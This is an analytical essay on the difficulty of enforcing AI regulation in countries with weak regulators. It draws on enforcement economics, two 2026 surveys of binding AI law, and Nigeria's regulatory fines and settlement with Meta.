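# Can AI rules be enforced in countries with weak regulators?

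## What enforcement requires and what AI rules ask of a regulator

AI regulation consists of the legal duties that governments place on companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI). Enforcement means getting companies to carry out those duties. This job usually falls to a regulator, which may be a data protection authority (the public body that enforces a country's privacy law), a telecoms or medicines agency, or a new AI office. Many countries outside the United States, China and the European Union are now writing AI rules. Few of them have a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can go into many products. These countries' regulators would have to apply the rules to companies that are much larger than they are and mostly based abroad.

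A binding rule carries a legal duty and a sanction, but it binds in practice only if it changes what companies do. That takes enforcement capacity, which is the staff, money, skills, legal powers and independence a regulator needs to detect breaches, prove them and make companies obey its orders. A weak regulatory state is a country whose laws may be complete on paper but whose regulators lack the capacity to enforce many of them. The term describes the regulators, not the country's income or worth. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) reports that many countries in the region lack the expertise and resources to audit AI systems, enforce compliance or assess algorithmic risks. Data protection laws, which many countries passed some years earlier, give an idea of the effects of such a shortage.

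### From a breach to changed conduct

To enforce a rule, a regulator has to learn of a breach, investigate it, prove it, impose a sanction, defend the sanction on appeal, collect any fine and check that the company has changed its conduct.

The state can learn of a breach at little expense when victims know who harmed them, because they complain or sue. When victims don't know, the state has to investigate, as Polinsky and Shavell explain in *law, public enforcement of* (2008), their survey of the economics of the subject. Much of the harm that AI rules cover is hidden in this way. A person whom an algorithm turns down for a loan may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Investigating costs money before it produces a case, and even paperwork can overwhelm a small office. Several regulators told Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson, in *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators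 Face*, that keeping a register of organisations that handle personal data had drawn their staff away from enforcement. That study, for the media-development organisation Internews, is based on a 2021 roundtable of African and Latin American regulators and on eight interviews. Budget figures support the regulators' claims to be short of resources, though they have an obvious reason to make such claims. In 2018 the median African country gave its data protection authority $500,000 and 14 staff, and the median Latin American country $400,000 and 13. The North American figures were $58 million and 647.

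The lack of specialists hurts investigations most. A former Latin American regulator told Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson that a serious inquiry into a data breach needs computer scientists who can read the company's records, but that these people earn too much elsewhere to join a public authority. The evidence may also be in another country, beyond the regulator's powers.

What the regulator then has to prove depends on how the legislature wrote the rule. Under strict liability, Polinsky and Shavell note, an authority need only measure the harm. Under a fault rule, it must also determine what proper conduct would have been and show that the company fell short. A duty to take reasonable care over the risks of an AI system is a fault rule, so a breach is expensive to prove. The judge must also be able to follow the proof, and many African courts have little experience even with data protection.

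The law can make a sanction worthless, even though imposing one should take few resources. Argentina's 2000 privacy statute set a maximum fine of 100,000 pesos, when a peso was worth a dollar. Inflation eroded its value, and Eduardo Bertoni, who ran the country's authority from 2016 to 2020, put the maximum at barely $500 in a foreword to the Internews study. Elsewhere the authority can bring only criminal prosecutions, which are delayed in overloaded courts.

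Rich regulators also struggle with appeals and collection. Ireland's Data Protection Commission polices many of the largest technology companies for the European Union. Under Irish law, its fines are not payable until a court confirms them, and an appeal stops collection. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that the commission imposed €4.04 billion over six years and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Of the €652 million it imposed in 2024, companies had paid €582,500. The commission may yet collect much of the money, but meanwhile it has to pay for years of litigation, which an office with 14 staff could hardly do.

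Verifying that a fined company has complied takes a second investigation, which needs the same engineers as the first. Without this check, a company can pay the fine and carry on as before. A Latin American interviewee described companies for which paying was cheaper than making the structural changes the law required.

A breach leads to changed conduct only if the regulator succeeds at all seven steps. If it succeeds four times in five at each step, only about one breach in five will lead to changed conduct (0.8 to the seventh power is 0.21). Failure at a late step also weakens the earlier ones. If nobody collects the fines, companies have less reason to cooperate with investigators, and people have less reason to complain.

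### When it pays a company to comply

Economists since Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and more formally since Gary Becker in 1968, have treated a breach as a bet. The company compares what it gains with what it can expect to pay. With collection as a separate term, since the Irish figures show how much it matters, the company complies when

p × c × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and proves the breach, c the share of the fine it collects, F the fine and G the gain from the breach.

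In an invented case, the breach is worth $5 million and the fine is $30 million. A strong regulator has p = 0.5 and c = 0.9, so the expected payment is 0.5 × 0.9 × $30 million = $13.5 million, and the company complies. A weak regulator applying the same law has p = 0.1 and c = 0.2, so the expected payment is $0.6 million, and the breach is worth more than eight times that.

Fixing one weakness is not enough here. If the weak regulator hires investigators and raises p to 0.5, but still collects a fifth of its fines, the expected payment rises only to $3 million. If it reforms collection but not detection, the expected payment rises to $2.7 million. Both amounts are below $5 million. A donor who pays only for training, or a parliament that reforms only the courts, could do good work without changing what companies do.

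Legislators could raise the fine instead at no cost, but a larger fine may bring in less money. Becker argued that a high fine with a low chance of detection can deter as well as a low fine with a high chance, for less money. In the example, the fine would have to exceed $250 million, fifty times the gain. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons why such fines work less well in practice than in theory, including that companies can move assets out of reach and that people regard very high penalties for modest harms as unfair. The collected share, c, also probably falls as the fine, F, rises, because companies have more reason to fight a large fine. The Irish totals seem to fit this pattern, with some small sums paid and nearly all the large ones outstanding. If raising the fine to $250 million cut c from 0.2 to 0.02, the expected payment would be $0.5 million, less than before.

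Mistaken fines also weaken deterrence. Suppose the weak regulator, short of skilled staff, has a 0.05 chance of fining a company that did comply. Complying then lowers the chance of a fine only from 0.1 to 0.05, so the deterrent halves to $0.3 million. Officials who extort money from innocent companies have the same effect, and bribery weakens deterrence further by lowering what guilty companies pay.

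The condition is a first approximation because it leaves out legal costs, bad publicity and a company's standing with larger regulators, all of which can make a company comply even when the condition is not met. The company's estimate of p also matters more than the true value. Some unpunished breaches are consistent with good policy. Polinsky and Shavell show that a state that counts its enforcement costs should leave some harmful acts undeterred, because deterring the last few costs more than it saves.

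### The company's threat to leave

The example so far assumes that the company stays in the country. Suppose it could leave, makes a profit of $8 million a year there, and faces the $30 million fine. Paying would take nearly four years' profit, so it may prefer to leave. Suppose also that local businesses that depend on its service would lose $100 million if it left. A government that puts the chance of departure at 40 percent faces an expected loss of $40 million, which is more than the fine would raise even if paid in full. A threat to leave can work even if the company is bluffing, because the government cannot see how much the company values the market.

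Companies do sometimes leave a country. *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries* (Wren-Lewis, 2010) describes the privatisation of Mali's water and electricity company, which began in 2000. It followed a model that had worked in rich countries, with an independent regulator and prices that covered costs. Most people could not afford those prices. The government had to subsidise the firm, the firm could not meet its investment targets, and constant renegotiation involving politicians undermined the regulator. The foreign operator left after a failed attempt to rewrite the contract in 2005. A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet has much less to abandon than an operator with a network of pipes and wires.

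Enforcement depends on leverage, which is the state's ability to withhold something a company needs, such as a licence, radio spectrum, local assets or access to customers. For online services, access to customers is often the only leverage a state has, and its strength depends on the size of the market. Technology companies comply with European privacy law rather than give up the European market. A Latin American regulator told Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson that Google's usual answer to a decision against it was "Your laws do not apply to me." When WhatsApp changed its privacy policy in 2021, South Africa's regulator took the matter to the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, hoping that many small markets together would have the leverage of a large one. When Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson conducted their interviews, the regulator was still discussing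 with the assembly what approach to take.

A small market does not necessarily make G small. A company that sells one product worldwide may have to build a separate version to obey one country's law, and that costs about the same whether the country has five million users or five hundred million.

### Capacity, leverage and political will

Jean-Jacques Laffont, a French economist who spent his last years studying regulation in poor countries, thought that good laws were fairly easy to import but hard to enforce. In *Enforcement, Regulation and Development* (2001), he attributed this difficulty to a lack of money and technical resources, corruption in enforcement bodies, and regulators' weak bargaining position. If we widen corruption to include governments that do not want a rule enforced, these become three explanations of weak enforcement: too little capacity, too little political will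 and too little leverage.

Laffont's examples from African telecoms show how hard it is to tell whether a regulator lacks lawyers or lacks backing. In Côte d'Ivoire, the operator CItelecom repeatedly missed the quality and expansion targets in its contract, but the regulator never used the contract's penalties. In 1998 the regulator ordered CItelecom to raise its payphone prices so that a rival paying for access to its network could compete, and the company refused for a long time. In Tanzania, the mobile operator Mobitel launched service outside the region that the regulator said its licence covered. The regulator tried to shut the service down, the courts and the president became involved, and in the end every mobile licence became national. Both companies had licences and equipment in the country, so in theory the state had leverage over them.

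Low capacity can itself be a political choice. Wren-Lewis notes that governments sometimes underfund a regulator on purpose. In 2000 Argentina's president vetoed the clause that would have made the privacy authority independent, citing the budget, and until 2017 it sat inside a ministry whose minister could dismiss the authority's director. Whom a regulator pursues is a rough guide to what it lacks. If it fines local companies but not foreign ones, it probably lacks leverage, and if it fines companies but never government bodies, it probably lacks will. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson found both patterns. A regulator that pursues nobody could lack capacity, leverage or will.

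The right remedy depends on why the regulator is weak. More engineers will not help a regulator whose minister blocks its cases, and a fully independent regulator in a small market still has little power over a company abroad. *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2009) builds a general account on Laffont's work, and the version in Wren-Lewis's thesis distinguishes four limits: regulators' capacity, regulators' accountability, governments' ability to keep their commitments, and governments' ability to raise revenue. The remedies for these limits can conflict. Scarce expertise is a reason to pool regulators into one agency or share them between countries, while corruption is a reason to have several, because a company gains nothing by bribing one official if another will report the same facts. Similarly, a regulator that cannot audit costs does best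 to cap the price and let the company keep what it saves, but this leaves an efficient company with a large profit to protect and more money for bribes.

Some weak enforcement may cost more to fix than the fix is worth. In Laffont's model, a regulator that spends more on enforcement is more likely to hold the company to its contract; if enforcement fails, the two sides renegotiate. The more it costs to raise public money, the less the government should spend on enforcement. So even an honest government in a poor country, where raising money costs more, would rationally enforce less than a rich one.

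This literature's advice to keep rules simple carries over readily to AI. For charges to use a telecoms or power network, Laffont recommended a few broad categories over exact prices, which require detailed inspection and leave the regulator too much discretion. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecoms regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many procedures worked so long as something restrained arbitrary official action, and that a credible commitment might require inflexible rules. Their concern was governments that break promises to investors, which is nearly the reverse of companies that ignore governments. But a fixed rule also gives a company less to argue about, although it goes out of date, as Argentina's 100,000 pesos did.

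### What three AI instruments demand

AI laws place duties on providers, who build an AI model or system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it in their own work. Three instruments are common in these laws. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer faces extra duties. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An audit mandate legally requires an AI system or its developer to be checked, either by the company itself or by an outside auditor. Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority, within a set time, about serious harm or a dangerous failure.

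| Instrument | What the regulator must see | What it must judge | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | How much computation a developer used, often in a data centre abroad | Whether the total is over the line | Apply the extra duties and enforce each of them |
| Audit mandate | The audit report, and enough of the system to test it | Whether the auditor was competent and independent, and how serious the faults are | Reject poor audits and order repairs |
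| Incident reporting | Reported incidents, and signs of unreported ones | How serious each is, what caused it and whether it could recur | Warn others, require a fix and penalise silence |

The compute threshold comes closest to Laffont's broad categories, because the regulator only has to compare two numbers to judge whether a developer has crossed it. It is harder to observe how much compute the developer used, because the main evidence is the developer's own records. The threshold also determines only who owes the extra duties. The regulator still has to go through all seven steps to get those duties performed.

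An audit mandate makes the company pay for technical inspection, which appeals to a regulator that cannot hire engineers. But someone at the regulator must still be able to tell a thorough report from an empty one, and that takes some of the same expertise.

Incident reporting looks the cheapest to enforce, because the company supplies the facts. According to Polinsky and Shavell, self-reporting spares the authority the cost of finding and proving a breach, and a company will report if doing so costs it slightly less than the expected fine for staying silent. In the worked example, that expected fine is $13.5 million under the strong regulator and $0.6 million under the weak one. A company dealing with the weak regulator will therefore report only incidents whose disclosure costs it less than $0.6 million in penalties, lawsuits and lost customers, and serious incidents are likely to cost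 more.

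## How much AI law outside the leading jurisdictions is binding

None of the seven steps of enforcement can begin without a binding rule. Most of what governments have written about AI so far is soft law, which means strategies, guidelines and statements of principle that a company can ignore without a legal penalty. In the summer of 2026, two research teams published counts that show how little binding law exists outside the leading jurisdictions. They counted different things, which limits what the results can prove about weak regulators.

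### Two ways of counting

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and was produced for the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation. Researchers in each country gathered evidence from November 2023 to September 2025 on 17 policy areas, such as children's rights, safety and security, and public procurement. For each area, they recorded whether the national government had a framework, whether it was binding, and whether the government had done anything to carry it out. A framework could be anything from a statute to a set of guidelines. The index counts each policy area in each country separately, so a single broad law can count many times.

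In the Global South, which here means economies that the United Nations classes as developing, 22% of the areas with a framework had a binding one, compared with 58% in the Global North. Northern countries also have frameworks in more areas, averaging 11.1 of the 17 compared with 4.7 in the South, which widens the gap. Multiplying these figures gives binding rules in about six areas for the average northern country and about one for the average southern country.

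The index's regional figures vary widely across the South. Each is a share of all policy areas, including those with no framework.

| Region (number of countries) | Binding framework | Non-binding framework | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America (2) | 56% | 26% | 18% |
| Europe (32) | 46% | 26% | 29% |
| South and Central America (14) | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Asia and Oceania (30) | 8% | 32% | 59% |
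| Africa (39) | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| Middle East (10) | 3% | 46% | 51% |
| Caribbean (8) | 2% | 10% | 88% |

Binding law is also growing mainly in the North. Between the index's first edition in 2024 and its second, Adams and colleagues recorded 76 gains in enforceability, 67 in the North and nine in the South. The European Union's AI Act and other EU regulations account for 51 of the North's gains, because the index credits EU law separately to each of the 21 member states it covers. Without those 51, the North gained 16 and the South nine.

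The second count, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI. The researchers chose jurisdictions where no local company had trained a model at the frontier, which they set at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The sample includes Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and India, but also Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the EU. The researchers picked the twenty for regional spread and for the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from them. The results therefore describe places without a frontier developer, many of which have strong regulators.

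Five researchers searched each jurisdiction's statutes, regulatory guidance, strategies and bills. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, and documents that dealt with risks specific to such models. From the resulting 101 documents, they extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI systems, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Each section with such provisions normally counted as one record, whatever its length or importance. A language model proposed codes for most records, a researcher checked each against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

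Of the 382 provisions identified, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the only African countries in the sample, had none. The index's figure for the Global South is also 22%, but this is a coincidence, since the index figure is a share of policy areas in developing countries and this one is a share of provisions in a mostly richer group.

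Schwab and colleagues coded the wording of each provision separately from its legal status, and the two often don't match. They classed 94 provisions as requirements based on wording, but most of those are in documents without legal force. The binding provisions often leave out the companies that build the models. All twelve of the United Kingdom's binding provisions are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime, and none places a duty on a model's provider.

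The choice of subject can reverse a country's result. In the index, Nigeria has binding protection for children because its 2023 privacy act restricts decisions made solely by automated systems. In the narrower count, it has only an unpassed bill. One 2025 decree gives Peru binding rules in 13 of the index's 17 areas, but Schwab and colleagues record only prohibitions there, in a criminal statute. Much of the binding "AI law" in poorer countries is thus general law that also applies to AI. This is not a drawback for enforcement, since a privacy act may already have a regulator.

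### Who would do the enforcing

The index's figures for implementation look more encouraging than those for binding law, but the index counts almost any government activity as implementation. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of the areas with a framework (66% in the North and 45% in the South). The most common kind was training, which may be useful but does not detect breaches. Of the 104 countries with a framework, 70 had held courses or workshops to carry it out, while only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring results.

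Schwab and colleagues also listed the 144 public bodies named in their documents, only nine of which are dedicated AI regulators. Nearly half of the 144 hold enforcement powers, and most are ministries or regulators that existed before they took on a role in AI. But the bodies with enforcement powers tend not to be the ones with specialist knowledge of AI. Of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those four has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

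Some governments have promised new bodies but not yet set them up. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026), an opinion article, describes four cases as of April 2026. Chowdhury and Das are former Bangladeshi civil servants who study AI at the University of Melbourne.

- **Bangladesh** released a national AI policy in early 2026 that proposes seven regulatory bodies and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. The authors expect one of these, a data governance authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the information technology ministry, most of them with no background in machine learning.
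- **Ghana** launched its AI strategy in October 2023, and the cabinet approved it in February 2026. The Responsible AI Office that it promised did not exist.
- **Rwanda** approved its policy in April 2023, at an estimated cost of $76.5 million over five years. It had raised $1.2 million, or 1.6%, and its Responsible AI Office had not opened.
- **Indonesia** published a strategy in 2020 that called for an AI ethics council. Nearly six years later there was no council.

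Rwanda's funding figure dates from 2023, the year it approved the policy, so the gap may have narrowed since. All four documents are policies or strategies, although the article's title refers to laws. An office set up under them would still need a statute before it could fine a company. Such plans count toward a country's score on the index, and Ghana and Indonesia score 38 and 39 out of 100, slightly above the world average of 35.

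The EU is late as well. The AI Act gave the 27 member states until August 2025 to put national arrangements in place, but Chowdhury and Das report that only eight had formally designated their enforcement bodies. Drafters missed the deadline for the technical standards that companies need to prove compliance, including with the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and were aiming for late 2026. The Act will not be fully in operation before 2027.

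Chowdhury and Das conclude that if the EU cannot keep pace, poorer countries have little chance. But the same facts suggest that the EU's regulatory model is slow for anyone to build, so a missed deadline is poor evidence of weak regulators. A better sign is what a country already has in place while it builds the new system. The EU has an AI Office of about 140 people, and its current privacy law has been in force since 2018. Chowdhury and Das report that Bangladesh's government databases cannot exchange data with one another.

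### Capacity, bargaining power or choice

The usual explanation for this gap is a shortage of capacity. Chowdhury and Das agree, and argue that the gap is structural, not a matter of political will. They cite another index, AGILE, which covers 40 countries and puts middle-income countries more than 40 percentage points behind high-income ones in their ability to implement regulation. They therefore recommend that governments connect their databases, fund one regulator properly, train civil servants before deploying AI, and start with two or three sectors before regulating the whole economy.

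Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropic funder, disagrees in a foreword to the index, arguing that frameworks in the Global South stay non-binding for reasons that have little to do with legal skill. Peru has written one of the South's most comprehensive binding AI laws, and Uruguay has given people who work through digital platforms the right to organise. Dhar argues that such countries lack bargaining power because they have to regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace, while the models, infrastructure and capital are elsewhere. Dhar thinks helping the South to "catch up" would leave it just as dependent, and wants southern countries to negotiate global rules together. Adams and colleagues lean the same way in the body of the index, describing governments trying to attract investment and secure access to infrastructure that a few powerful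 companies dominate.

Dhar's examples show that a southern government can draft and pass detailed binding law, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Peru and Uruguay legislated despite depending on foreign technology much as their neighbours do, so dependence alone cannot explain why others did not. A good statute also doesn't show that a country has enough capacity, since a few able lawyers can write a decree that nobody is equipped to enforce. Bargaining power probably matters more after a law has passed, when a regulator tries to apply it to a company abroad. Uruguay may have an easier time than Peru here, because its law covers platforms that need workers in the country, while many of the AI providers covered by Peru's decree may need only customers there.

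A lack of capacity and a lack of bargaining power can also be hard to separate. Chowdhury and Das report that a Google paper recommending the use of cloud services guided Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that Google committed $2.1 million to the strategy's development. A government that cannot pay for its own policy work may accept help from a company it will later have to regulate. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme, lists both shortages in the index's other foreword, along with a lack of infrastructure and finance.

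Neither explanation covers governments that could write binding rules but prefer not to. Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can afford regulators, yet the Middle East has binding frameworks in only 3% of policy areas. Schwab and colleagues found no binding provisions on general-purpose AI in Japan, Switzerland or Israel. An expert they interviewed in Canada said the country was reluctant to pass a general AI law because it prioritised commercialising the technology. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding bills in the sample, but none has passed. A low share of binding law therefore does not show that a country's regulators are weak. Some governments may choose soft law because they do not expect to be able to enforce anything stricter, but the counts do not show which ones.

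### Legal form and actual conduct

Most importantly, neither count measures whether companies comply. Adams and colleagues assess only governments. Schwab and colleagues coded what documents require, and state that they did not observe whether anyone files the required reports or authorities act on them. They recorded each body's legal powers but not its staff, budget or technical ability.

These counts bear on only one term in the earlier condition for compliance, the penalty, by showing roughly where the law provides for one. They don't measure the chance of proof or the share of fines collected. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law, which lets people contest decisions made solely by machines, and the EU's privacy regulation both count as binding in the index, but their regulators probably have very different chances of proving a breach by a foreign AI company.

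The index's one measure of conduct concerns governments. Its researchers found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights or democracy, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. France, Germany and the Netherlands are on the list despite having plenty of binding law, so a country can rank near the top for its rules while its government does things those rules are meant to prevent. The list cannot show that binding law fails, however, because Adams and colleagues caution that such cases are easier to find in open societies.

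Nonbinding rules can also have more effect than their legal form suggests. An expert in Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", partly because they want to keep selling to the government. In Chile, industry at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. In 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note on AI that is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

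## Nigeria's privacy fines against Meta

Nigeria has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, but it does have laws on privacy, consumer protection and advertising, each with a regulator. Since 2021, three of those regulators and several private claimants have brought cases against Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI regulator would face similar companies, which have many users in Nigeria and probably few assets there. The regulators imposed $290 million in penalties, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025). By early December 2026, nobody seemed to have published proof that Meta had paid any of it.

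### Eight orders and a settlement

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) opened its investigation on 20 September 2023, the year Nigeria passed the privacy act that the commission enforces. It exchanged letters with Meta and met its representatives several times. On 18 February 2025, after 17 months, it found that Meta had used the data of more than 60 million Nigerians without proper consent for behavioural advertising, which targets people based on what they do online. It ordered Meta to pay a "remedial fee" of $32.8 million and to take eight corrective measures.

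Meta challenged the orders in the Federal High Court in Abuja. On 4 March its lawyer asked the judge to suspend them, but the judge declined to do so before hearing both sides. Meta filed its full case on 19 March, arguing that the commission had denied it a fair hearing, and the commission replied that the court had no jurisdiction. The judge was due to rule on that objection, and on Meta's request to amend its filings, on 3 October. The Nigerian business news site Nairametrics (2025) reported that the two sides instead told the court that day that they were negotiating. They signed a settlement on 30 October, and the court adopted it as its judgment on 3 November. The commission gave up its orders before any judge had decided whether they were lawful.

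The terms stayed confidential until April 2026, when the newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies of the settlement and the judgment. Its account, republished by allAfrica as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), quotes enough of both for readers to compare them.

| The commission's orders, February 2025 | The settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Get express, specific consent before using personal data for behavioural advertising | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis", including for behavioural advertising |
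| Assess how its algorithms affect human rights and Nigeria's democratic development | Meet the privacy act's requirements for impact assessments |
| Rewrite the privacy policy to explain the risks of profiling, especially to health | No specific clause, only a general duty to process data transparently |
| Stop sending data abroad without the commission's approval | Provide "safeguards" for transfers abroad |
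| Stop collecting data about non-users from users | No specific clause |
| Link to videos on the dangers of unlawful data processing, made with institutions the commission approves | Nothing |
| Give Nigerian users and businesses opportunities similar to those in Europe and the United States | Nothing |
| Adopt adequate safeguards, including prompt deletion of unlawful personal data | Use "best endeavours" to keep improving its safeguards |
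| Pay $32.8 million | Pay the commission's lawyers |

The duties in the settlement were already in the privacy act, as the data protection lawyer Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse told Premium Times. Nigeria gave up the specific requirements that made the original order easier to enforce. To check the consent order, an official could open Facebook in Lagos and see whether it asked for consent. The settlement's phrase "an appropriate lawful basis" leaves Meta free to argue that its terms of service are a contract that makes the advertising necessary, as it did in another Nigerian court the following year. "Best endeavours" is also harder to enforce, because the commission would have to show that Meta did not try hard enough. If Meta breaks the settlement, the commission will have to investigate and prove a breach again.

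The order on transfers was probably the hardest for Meta to accept. In June 2023 the company told Nigerian regulators that it stored WhatsApp users' data in the United States, the European Union and Singapore, according to FCCPC and NDPC's *Investigative Report* (2023). If Meta had needed approval for every transfer, the commission would have had almost a veto over services that run on foreign servers, a power it does not get from a duty to provide safeguards.

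The settlement also releases Meta from all claims over the matter, with no admission of wrongdoing. The commission can pursue future breaches, but it cannot start new proceedings or issue new orders on the same matter. It is unclear whether continuing an existing advertising practice would count as a new breach.

The commission disputes that it cancelled the fine. Its spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, told BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, that the two sides had reduced it. Dosekun said Meta had paid part to the government and the rest had become commitments. The commission has not disclosed how much Meta paid. The commitments included privacy campaigns on Facebook in January and February 2026 and a translation of the privacy act into local languages. In June 2026 the commission launched a two-year programme of public awareness, research and training, which it described as part of the settlement,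 according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026).

This is hard to reconcile with the text that Premium Times quotes. The settlement sets aside the final orders, including the fee, and the only payment it reportedly mentions is the lawyers' fees. Meta's offer of "specific remedial considerations" may cover the two-year programme, but none of the quoted clauses describes such a programme. PPC Land, a marketing news site that also saw the court papers, reported that Meta would pay the full $32.8 million, but the clauses it quotes set aside the order to pay. The commission's statement that nothing in the settlement limits its powers also conflicts with the clause against new proceedings. A side agreement could explain the differences, but neither party has published one, or a receipt. Until one of them does, the court text is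 better evidence than the spokesperson's description.

The programme may do some good, since many Nigerian organisations do not follow basic privacy rules. But it is also expected to support policy work on AI, platform governance and cross-border data transfers, and the commission had ruled against Meta partly over such transfers. Google's funding of Nigeria's AI strategy raised the same problem. An association of privacy lawyers has threatened to sue the commission, arguing that it had no power to negotiate the fee away.

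### The competition commission's $220 million fine

The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) had started earlier, with a case about WhatsApp. In January 2021 WhatsApp told users worldwide that they had to accept a new privacy policy to keep using the app. The FCCPC began looking into the policy that May. In June it sent Meta its preliminary findings and asked why it should not rule against the company. Meta disputed the findings in July and October, met the investigators in March 2022 and sent a longer reply in April. The next step in the investigative report is a market study in May 2023, 13 months later. The FCCPC and the NDPC, which ran the investigation jointly, finished the report that November. Meta offered remedies in April 2024. The FCCPC rejected them and imposed the fine in July, 38 months after it had started.

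Investigators could see much of the evidence from Nigeria. They documented a pop-up that appeared more and more often to users who had not accepted the policy, until "update" was the only button left. They also compared WhatsApp's policies for Nigeria and Europe, and argued that Meta offered Europeans better terms even though Nigerian privacy rules gave similar protection. That comparison supported a finding of discrimination without any access to Meta's internal systems. When the commission needed technical help, it turned to Nigeria's information technology agency, as ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* describes. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, considers this arrangement a workable substitute for in-house specialists.

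The $220 million fine was small for Meta, at less than half a day of its worldwide advertising revenue on PPC Land's figures for the third quarter of 2025. ARTICLE 19 considered the orders on Meta's conduct highly significant. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, these orders required Meta to stop sharing WhatsApp data without voluntary, informed consent and to return to the 2016 opt-in model. Meta also had to add a consent screen, which both commissions would approve in advance.

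On 25 April 2025 the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal dismissed Meta's appeal. FCCPC (2025) reports that the tribunal found the investigation fair, confirmed that a competition regulator could act on privacy, and set aside only one order, for lack of legal basis. It also awarded the commission $35,000 in investigation costs, almost certainly too little to cover three years of staff time. Nairametrics (2025) reported that the companies had 60 days to pay. The day after the ruling, WhatsApp announced that it would appeal again and ask for a stay.

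The deadline passed in June 2025. Two months later the commission told Techpoint Africa that it had no update, and Meta did not reply to the site's questions. In September 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* reported that the company was negotiating with the commission after losing its first appeal. Neither side appears to have announced a deal or a payment by early December. Unless interest runs on the debt, holding on to the $220 million for the 15 months to September 2026 would be worth about $14 million to Meta, assuming a 5% annual return.

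The data protection commission's settlement may have encouraged these talks. Tracy Keshi of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, a Nigerian media organisation, told Premium Times that the settlement could set a precedent for large companies to avoid penalties by negotiating. If the competition commission also settles, the consent screen will matter more than the final sum. An official can check for the screen on any phone in Nigeria, but could not check a promise of best endeavours that way.

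### The threat to leave

After the tribunal's ruling, Meta warned that it might reconsider its operations in Nigeria if the regulatory environment became "increasingly unfavourable", according to the Media Foundation for West Africa's *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for ‘violations’*. Reports disagree about which services Meta meant. The competition commission referred to WhatsApp, while *Quitting Nigeria does not absolve you of liability, FCCPC tells Meta*, from the Nigerian investigative newsroom ICIR, refers to Facebook and Instagram. A company risks little by making a threat this vague, because it can stay without having to back down.

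The commission responded on 3 May in FCCPC's *Quitting Nigeria Does Not Absolve Meta of Liability* (2025), calling the warning a calculated attempt to turn the public against the regulator and pointing out that leaving would not cancel the fine. That may be correct in law, but if Meta left, the regulator would have even fewer assets to seize. The commission also claimed that Meta had never threatened to leave other places that penalised it, such as Texas, the EU and India. Techpoint Africa, by contrast, mentioned a history of similar threats in other regions and doubted the Nigerian one because Meta had carried out none of them.

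Such a threat puts pressure on a regulator because carrying it out would harm the people the regulator is trying to protect. In *Nigeria's users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025), a joint statement, ARTICLE 19 and African digital rights groups warned that a withdrawal would cut millions of Nigerians off from one of their main ways to communicate, but still urged the authorities to stand firm.

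Nigeria can make a threat of its own. Its heaviest sanction is to block a service, as it did with Twitter in June 2021. But the public would lose WhatsApp whether Nigeria blocked it or Meta withdrew it, so the stronger side is the one that could bear that loss for longer. Meta would lose more than 60 million users, and other governments might take its departure as a reason to depend on it less. Nigeria's government would have to face those users, many of whom would probably blame it. Neither side has tested the other, and the Twitter ban is not much of a guide to who would give way, because it ended with what the government described as a deal, whose terms are still secret.

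It is unclear whether Meta's threat to leave achieved anything. The competition commission publicly rejected it, and Meta kept its services running after the payment deadline. Meta had little reason to leave, since an appeal or negotiations could postpone payment. The data protection commission did settle, six months after the threat. Dosekun said the commission wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses", which could reflect a fear of losing Meta or a preference for cooperation.

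### The advertising council's defeat in court

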